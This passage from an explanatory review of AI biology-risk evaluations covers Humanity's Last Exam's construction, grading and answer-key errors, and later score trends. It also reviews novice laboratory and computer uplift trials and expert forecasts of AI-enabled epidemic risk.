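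The allowance for multiple-choice questions matters because models can guess correctly. Suppose six models guess at random on a question with five options. The chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so requiring every model to fail would exclude almost three-quarters of the questions that no model could answer except by guessing. The chance that at most one is right is about 66%, so the actual rule, which allows one correct answer, excludes only about a third of them.

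The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the makers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding options. The attempts therefore probably include many revised versions of the same questions.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributors improve it. Organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set from the roughly 6,000 candidates that remained. The organizers published most of the approved questions and kept a private set to check later whether a model had merely learned the public ones. They added a second private set after the release, when thousands of late submissions came in.

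The public set shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,700, the number given in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, and then to 2,500. The makers removed questions that had errors or were too easy to look up. To find those that were too easy to look up, they searched for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checked each by hand. Scale Labs adds that questions from a backup pool replaced some of those removed. These changes barely affected scores.

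Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science and AI 10%. Physics makes up 9%, as do the humanities and social sciences combined. Chemistry makes up 7%, engineering 4%, and other subjects the remaining 9%. Biology, medicine and chemistry, the areas closest to biological and chemical weapons, together make up 18%.

### Why the first scores were so low

At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The filter would have produced low scores for any model the makers had used in it, so these results don't show that the models had almost no expert-level knowledge.

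Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions. A model always gets 600 of them right, never gets 300 right, and gets the other 100 right half the time. It scores 65% on the whole pool. The filter removes every question the model answers correctly, which leaves the 300 it can't answer and about 50 it happened to get wrong. When the same model takes the finished exam, with its ability unchanged, it gets about 25 of those 50 right and scores 25 out of 350, or 7%.

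The exam's makers attribute the scores above zero partly to models' inconsistency from one attempt to the next, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Summer Yue of Scale AI also said at the launch that the first correct answers might be due to randomness.

The questions that the filter's models got wrong were also hard for other models of similar strength. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filter, scored only 8.5%, on the text questions alone. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out months later, scored 7.8% on the full exam. The low scores of the models in the filter were therefore not just due to chance.

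The Humanity's Last Exam paper also describes the results as a marked gap between models and human experts, but it gives no human scores. Nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so a single person would presumably score very low. A fair comparison would need a specialist for each question, and even those specialists might disagree with many of the official answers.

### How a second model marks the answers

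The makers prompt each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They then give the response and the official answer to a judge model, o3-mini. The judge copies out the response's final answer, states whether it differs meaningfully from the official one, and marks the response right or wrong. It should accept equivalent forms of the official answer and small numerical errors.

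The judge must not solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. This means the marking takes little computation and is fairly consistent, and it stops the judge from replacing an expert's answer with its own. But when the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly always loses the mark.

Some questions are harder to mark than others. One sample question asks for a translation of a short inscription on a Roman tombstone. Two good translations may share few words, so the choice of judge can affect the score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, updated several of its tests in August, including this exam. Improved grading raised scores slightly, and the order of the models hardly changed.

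### Measuring overconfidence

Humanity's Last Exam uses the stated confidence figures to compute a calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence each, about 70 should be correct.

To compute the error, researchers sort the answers by confidence and divide them into groups. For each group they find the difference between the average confidence, *c*, and the share of correct answers, *a*. They then combine the groups as follows:

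calibration error = √( Σ (*n* / *N*) × (*c* − *a*)² )

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, and Σ is a sum over all the groups. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the differences, so large ones count for much more than small ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them it says it is 90% confident, but only one answer is right (20%), a gap of 0.7. On the other five it says it is 50% confident, and two are right (40%), a gap of 0.1. The calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = √0.25 = 0.5, or 50%. A simple average of the two gaps would be 40%.

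GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%. Since it got under 3% of the questions right, it must have stated very high confidence in answers that were nearly all wrong. The error was 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-5.

Part of any such improvement comes automatically with a higher score. A model that always says it is 95% confident has a calibration error of 90% when it gets 5% of the questions right and 50% when it gets 45% right, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, 25.3% and 21.6%, so the 22-point difference between their errors suggests that GPT-5 was less overconfident. Overconfidence has some bearing on danger, since a beginner is more likely to waste time and materials on a wrong answer if the model sounds sure of it.

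The marking can slightly distort the calibration error. If a model ignores the instruction to state its confidence, the judge records 100%, which makes the model look overconfident. Wrong official answers also raise the error, because the judge marks confident, correct answers as wrong.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The reviewers checked whether each question followed the rules, but many solutions were too specialized for them to verify fully. According to Phan and colleagues, the makers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the makers offered rewards for error reports and checked each report themselves, consulting the question's contributor when necessary.

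In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, tested one of them on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and noticed errors. It then checked the questions using AI analysis and human review. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the questions or showed them to be misleading. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of checked questions.

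The makers replied with lower figures. Before the release, they had hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organizers, contributors and students then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The makers removed or revised questions with similar problems, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, and repeated the exercise with another 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

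The makers of Humanity's Last Exam separately reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. They say the 25% figure and the method behind it are close to FutureHouse's, so the two sides disagree more about how much dissent makes an answer wrong than about the questions themselves.

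Each way of counting has some merit. If three reviewers check a good question and each has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so counting every dissent can make a sound test look bad. But the makers' procedure lets contributors defend their answers, and contributors have a stake in keeping their questions in the test. Some reviewers may also give way to a determined specialist who is wrong.

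The makers also defend the questions themselves. In several cases, a decades-old paper settled the matter, but only one reviewer knew of it. Some questions depend on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option offered, so a critic who searches the literature for the best possible answer may be answering a different question. These are fair points, but if only the contributor has seen the experimental evidence, nobody else can tell whether the official answer is right.

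The difficulty filter probably raised the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the questions. Of the 950 sound questions, the filter rejects the 760 that the models solve and keeps 190. But it keeps nearly all 50 faulty ones, since a model that solves a faulty question correctly appears to have failed it. The error rate rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240) before any reviewer sees the questions. The prizes may have added to this, since a contributor could win money with a question that was hard only because it was ambiguous.

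### What happens when researchers correct the key

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts checked each question, answer and solution, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain, often because they lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them.

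More than 27% of the exam was sound, because many of the revisions fixed only the contributor's written solution, which isn't used in marking. The scores allow a rough estimate of how many revisions affected marking. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points on the questions where the team had changed the question or the official answer, and by 9.95 points on all the text questions. If accuracy on the other questions didn't change, the first group makes up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the text questions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores give the same figure.

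The team changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text questions. That share is well above the makers' 15.4%, though it includes fixes to notation as well as corrections to wrong answers.

One of their examples, from computer science, concerns a way to speed up a language model by having a smaller model draft text that the larger one accepts or rejects piece by piece. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. Their reading is more natural, but an engineer could defend the original, so a corrected key can still contain judgments that another expert would dispute.

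| Model | Original, all text questions | Corrected, all text questions | Original, changed questions only | Corrected, changed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

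Each model in the table scored higher on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. One would expect this if the filter had let in questions that models could already solve. It could also mean that the team favored the models' answers too much, since it could see them while making corrections. Both effects may be present, and only experts who hadn't seen any model's answers could separate them.

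All six models scored higher after the corrections, but their order stayed the same, so either version shows which model is ahead. Their absolute scores are much less certain. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63% to 28%, so much of its apparent overconfidence there came from errors in the original answer key.

### The highest meaningful score

If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, someone who knew every correct answer would score about 85%. Given the margin of error in the makers' audit, this ceiling could be from about 80% to 90%. For biology, chemistry and health, the ceiling is about 82% by the makers' count, 75% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count an answer as wrong, and 71% by FutureHouse's figure. These ceilings are estimates, because experts can disagree with an answer that is right.

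A model can score above the ceiling only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. This might happen because the model was exposed to the key or has become good at predicting what a contributor would think. Once models approach 85% on the original questions, a further gain is therefore as likely to come from matching the key's errors as from improved ability.

The makers expected models to reach this point. The *Nature* paper announces HLE-Rolling, a version that they will update regularly with corrections and new questions, so that researchers can switch to it when the original stops being useful. The updates make the answers harder to memorize, but scores from different months may not be comparable unless each comes with a version number.

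They have also released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis describes it as a refined and updated version of the exam, made by cleaning up the original questions with help from research communities. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. In that description, Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why the makers chose these 1,000 questions over the other 1,500. If they favored questions that current models fail, the filter would again lower scores and select for faulty questions.

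*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond. This score isn't directly comparable to scores on the full exam, which has a different mix of subjects and more errors in its answer key.

### Scores since the launch

| Model | Tested by | Questions and tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The exam's makers | Full set | 2.7 |
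| o1 | The exam's makers | Full set | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The exam's makers | Full set | 21.6 |
| GPT-5 | The exam's makers | Full set | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhai and colleagues | Text questions | 40.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis | Text questions | 55.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | With tools | 74.2 |

In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on the full exam. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best model that Zhai and colleagues tested for their February 2026 paper scored 40.4% on the text questions, so by that measure the forecast was a little early.

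Some of the progress came from models that reason at length before they answer. In the makers' tests, accuracy rose steadily as models wrote more, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The makers conclude that more reasoning isn't always better. But the short and long answers were to different questions, and models probably write most on the questions that are hardest for them, so the longest answers might be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped.

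The last increase in the table, from 55.5% to 74.2%, can't all be credited to a better model. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, and tools such as web search help a lot with questions that depend on an obscure fact. The makers had removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, but they identified those questions using small search models from early 2025. A newer model that can read dozens of papers will find many answers that those models missed.

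A search may also turn up the exam's answers, which are online. Developers can block sites known to host the questions, but catching every blog post that discusses a question is harder. Models can also learn the answers in training, so the makers list models released after the exam separately from earlier ones.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions could show how much memorization raises its public score. If a model scored 75% on the public set and 60% on private questions of the same difficulty, memorized answers would probably explain most of the gap. The *Nature* paper describes the private set but gives no scores on it.

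A score without tools is better evidence of what a model knows, but a score with tools is closer to what a user can get, and someone planning an attack can use a search engine too. It is a mistake to treat the difference between one model's score with tools and another's without them as progress.

### What a high score says about danger

According to the *Nature* paper, high accuracy on the exam would show that a model performs at expert level on questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that the model could do research independently. Helping with an attack is closer to research than to an exam because it takes a long series of steps and nobody supplies the question.

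*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), also built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closer to measuring that kind of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2% on the exam, scored 41.3% on the index at its high-effort setting. Its work was therefore worse than the professional's on most projects.

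The two percentages are on different scales, so the 33-point gap between them isn't meaningful by itself. The changes over time are more informative. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, while GPT-5 had already reached 25% on the exam. Performance on practical work lagged behind exam scores and then improved very quickly, so agents' inability to finish a freelance project justified dismissing the 2025 exam scores for only about a year.

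This pattern supports the view that general ability drives dangerous ability. Attackers and honest scientists both need a model that can read technical papers, spot mistakes, and change a plan when something fails. WMDP scores already rise closely with general ability, but its biology part is nearly saturated, whereas Humanity's Last Exam could still separate the best models in 2026. A strong general model may also be able to make up for gaps in its knowledge, since even the weak filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a text supplied to them.

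The first argument against using the exam this way is its mix of subjects. If a model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 25% to 75% and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by more than 20 points. The same improvement in biology and medicine would add only 5.5 points. A large rise in the overall score may therefore have nothing to do with biology. The exam's rules also exclude weapons from the biology questions, and the official answers to those questions are among the most disputed.

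Two equally capable models can also get the same exam score even if one is more dangerous. For example, one developer may have filtered virology out of the training data and blocked dangerous requests, while another did neither. No one has shown which exam score, if any, marks the point at which a model becomes useful to an attacker. Exam scores and practical ability rose over the same two years, but this is weak evidence of a fixed link, since the number of people using chatbots also rose.

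Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that difficult tests measure the best a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. Their Google team wrote 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four variants in a group right. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and laboratory work often requires reading images correctly.

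Small failure rates add up in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes a 20-step task only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). These compounding errors give some protection against misuse, but less than the figure suggests, because an attacker can check the results and try again. Repeating a step is much easier on a computer than when it takes a week in a laboratory.

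The general-ability argument is a convincing reason to pay attention to the exam, but the score doesn't measure danger, because the exam leaves out weapons, safeguards and practical work. A sudden rise in the score is a good reason for a developer to rerun its biological and cyber tests. Separate scores for biology and chemistry, graded with a corrected answer key, would better show which tests to run first.

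## From biology scores to what people can do in a laboratory

In April 2025 SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on its Virology Capabilities Test, but it was still unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. Researchers set out to test this that summer, and one of them explained why for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (METR, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provided part of the funding and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

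### Eight weeks at the bench

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

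The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The internet group had search engines, videos, textbooks and research papers. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the team blocked chatbots, email and messaging.

The five tasks together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes accurately with a pipette, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), get cells to produce a virus, and measure an amount of RNA. The virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core of the work.

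Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table shows the share of each group that completed each task.

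| Task | AI and internet (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| Cell culture | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| Virus production | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standard, under which chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. Cell culture came closest, at 5.9%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group's lead in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and was statistically significant.

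That is only moderate evidence that AI helped with cell culture. If AI made no difference to any of five independent tasks, the chance that at least one would reach significance at the 5% level by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this. But the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, which is consistent with AI having helped.

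### Signs of partial progress

Someone who gets nine-tenths of the way through a task counts as a failure in the table. Hong and colleagues therefore split the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

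The lead at 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also reached the third, so a few capable people in one group can put it ahead at every step. Chance would almost never produce such a result in 22 separate experiments, but it could more easily do so here.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in people's skill. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

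Partial progress matters for misuse because an attacker doesn't have to stop after eight weeks. A person who has the correct materials by then may succeed later, while someone who never worked out what to order probably won't.

### Why nine successes settle so little

If AI doubled a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks, one would expect about 10 successes in the AI group, compared with five in the internet group. That difference would not be significant by the test Hong and colleagues used, and neither would 12 successes against five. The AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the internet group's number. It couldn't have reached 13, because only 12 of its members completed the cloning task.

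Hong and colleagues also calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect an increase in the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. If AI doubled the odds, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the figure would be 73%.

Based on pilot work, the team expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 150 people, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder. When success is this rare, most participants provide no information about whether AI helps people finish, so a trial needs far more of them.

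The trial makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold gain, unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models. The 95% range for the core tasks runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A twofold gain remains possible, and a doubling would matter for an event as serious as a pandemic.

### Wrong advice and newer models

Participants in the AI group sent the models 23 messages a day on average. 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells is often the quickest way to ask about them. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a flask without contaminating it, which is hard to convey in text.

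In the cloning task, the AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials, which beginners would have had trouble noticing. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

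In their later analysis of the conversations, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Better answers would do little for participants who lacked only hands-on practice, but wrong advice is a separate obstacle, and newer models have already reduced it. The advice also seems to have been worst in cloning, the task that kept most people from completing the core set.

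The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do at the end of 2026. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 44% for o3 to about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and people have had another year to learn how to use chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But more accurate advice doesn't guarantee that more beginners will succeed, and only another trial with human participants could show whether they would.

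Developers are also building tests that look more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI built it because older tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be clearer than what scientists usually see. A model that can interpret messy results would help a beginner see some of what they would otherwise miss, but someone would still have to run the experiment.

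Trained scientists seem to face a similar limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less with experiments.

### Novices at a computer

Studies of biology tasks on a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices questions from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the coding tasks, each either with or without AI.

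On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' score from 5.1% to 27.7%, slightly above the 22.2% that experts scored without it. On SecureBio's related test about dangerous human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher than novices with AI only on general molecular biology (32.5% versus 25.3%).

The headline result, reported as novices being 4.16 times more accurate with AI, is a ratio of odds. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. That is still a very large effect, well beyond what chance could explain. The main weakness is that the written results depend on only ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good at using chatbots, since the study included people with experience of testing language models.

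The novices often did worse with AI than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% without a human, almost twice what the novices scored with AI. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and they may well have picked the worse answer when they couldn't tell which was right.

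Humanity's Last Exam appeared to be an exception, because the novices with AI scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. But this was also the test whose questions some participants had found in full online, so the result is weak evidence about the value of human involvement.

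Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because many of the questions were ordinary scientific problems, which a well-designed safeguard should let through.

A better way to measure refusals is to use questions that experts have sorted by danger. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 398 prompts that models should refuse from ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. They point out that if one model refuses a question, a person can ask another model that will answer it, so the strictest model provides limited protection.

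### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Part of the difference arises because uplift looks larger when the comparison group's resources are less useful. SecureBio kept a question in its virology test only if people couldn't answer it by searching the web, so novices with only the internet were bound to do badly. The laboratory tasks used common methods that many websites and videos explain, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture.

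One of the computer tasks supports this explanation. In a long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the research paper that described the method they needed. The AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%, which is no real difference. The models seem to have added little once both groups had the right paper. But this result is only suggestive, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

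In the written tests, a novice can also paste a ready-made problem into a chatbot, whereas participants in the laboratory had to notice and describe their problems themselves.

The third difference is that a wrong answer on a written test loses only one mark, while one failure in a chain of laboratory tasks can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a beginner has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of two tasks and a 15% chance at a third, with each outcome independent of the others. The chance of completing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.15, or 5.4%. If AI raises the chance on each of the two easier tasks to 70% but doesn't help with the hard one, the overall chance becomes 7.4%. A trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss a gain of two percentage points.

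The studies are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues show that models give untrained people answers they couldn't otherwise get, but Hong and colleagues show that in 2025 this was not enough to make many of them succeed in the laboratory.

### How far a score is from an estimate of risk

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the published biology tests of eight AI companies. Ho and Berg concluded that a model with poor scores probably adds little risk, but that good scores are highly ambiguous. Li and colleagues had proposed the same rule for WMDP, and Ho and Berg applied it to the full range of tests in use.

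They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often reminded them of a science quiz. They also had doubts about LAB-Bench, a set of tests of research skills. In one part, the model has to find an error that the test's makers inserted into a published laboratory protocol. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

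The companies described many of their other tests too poorly for readers to interpret them. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for worrying uplift at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether they could. Companies have good reasons to keep dangerous details private, but Ho and Berg doubt that publishing the range of a scale would help an attacker.

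Ho and Berg then considered the strongest sceptics' objections. Some sceptics believe the real obstacle is physical skill, which a written test can't measure. Others point to the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought both objections had merit but that neither ruled out the danger. They agreed with Anthropic's decision to add protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

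Their article came out just before the trial at Active Site began, and they predicted that even laboratory trials would leave a good deal unsettled. A trial can exaggerate the danger by giving people equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by ending too soon or recruiting people less determined than an attacker. Both problems apply to the work of Hong and colleagues. They supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and never required participants to connect the tasks into one project. But they stopped after eight weeks and paid participants by the hour.

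Turner's 2026 review is mainly about how far biology evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner drew on benchmarks, trials with human participants, and work on safeguards outside the models, such as the screening of DNA orders. All of these are needed because risk also depends on how many people might attempt an attack, what skills and equipment they already have, and how often defenses would stop them.

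*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and for realistic experiments with proper controls. The 2025 trial did much to meet the need for such experiments, but it was expensive and slow, and the models it used were out of date by the time its results appeared. Marshall and colleagues argue that such trials can't replace tests that developers can run on every new model. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a laboratory trial at regular intervals and check which cheap tests best predict its results.

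### What experts expect

Nobody can measure the chance of a future epidemic, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

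The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in a given year at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which means going from about one epidemic every 330 years to one every 67. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

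Most of the respondents didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already done so by April 2025. It compared o3 with the best of five teams of virologists, which partly answers the objection that SecureBio had tested its experts individually.

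The 1.5% figure is the experts' judgement, so it doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%. They were imagining a model that passed the test, and many probably pictured one that could do much else besides. When a model passes five years early, it is reasonable to raise the estimate of the danger, but also reasonable to decide that the test was easier than it looked or less closely connected to real work.

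A later survey gives some idea of how experts reacted. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey took place after o3 had matched virologists on the test, but before the results of the laboratory trial were known. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold increase, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. The respondents were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the test result.

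The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. The median doesn't show this disagreement, so it can make the estimate look firmer than it is.

Parry and colleagues asked the same people to predict the results of the trial itself. The table gives their median predictions of the share of each group that would complete the core tasks.

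| | AI and internet (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16 | 8 |
| Virologists | 40 | 30 |
| All respondents | 27 | 12 |
| Actual result | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, a smaller relative gain than the superforecasters expected. Their error was mostly that they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed at all, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work was to learn.

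After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the trial were repeated with 2026 models, they expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, rising to 11% with 2030 models. These predictions are cautious, but the people making them had just overestimated AI, while forecasters in the earlier survey had underestimated it by several years.

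The respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the risk slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. It rose less than the fivefold uplift partly because their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, which can happen to trained scientists regardless of what beginners can do, and partly because a beginner who completes the core tasks still faces other obstacles.

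### Specialized models, materials and intent

The three question sets test general language models, but some of the most important AI systems in biology don't answer questions. Scientists use biological design tools, which are trained on DNA or protein data, to predict structures or propose new sequences. Ho and Berg mention the argument that language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools could make the worst possible outcome worse.

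AI models trained on DNA can already design simple viruses. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, reported that they had used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, and doctors hope to use similar ones against resistant bacteria. No one could have anticipated this result from a language model's score on WMDP or the virology test. Much laboratory work also remained after the design, since skilled scientists had to make and test hundreds of candidates to find the few that worked.

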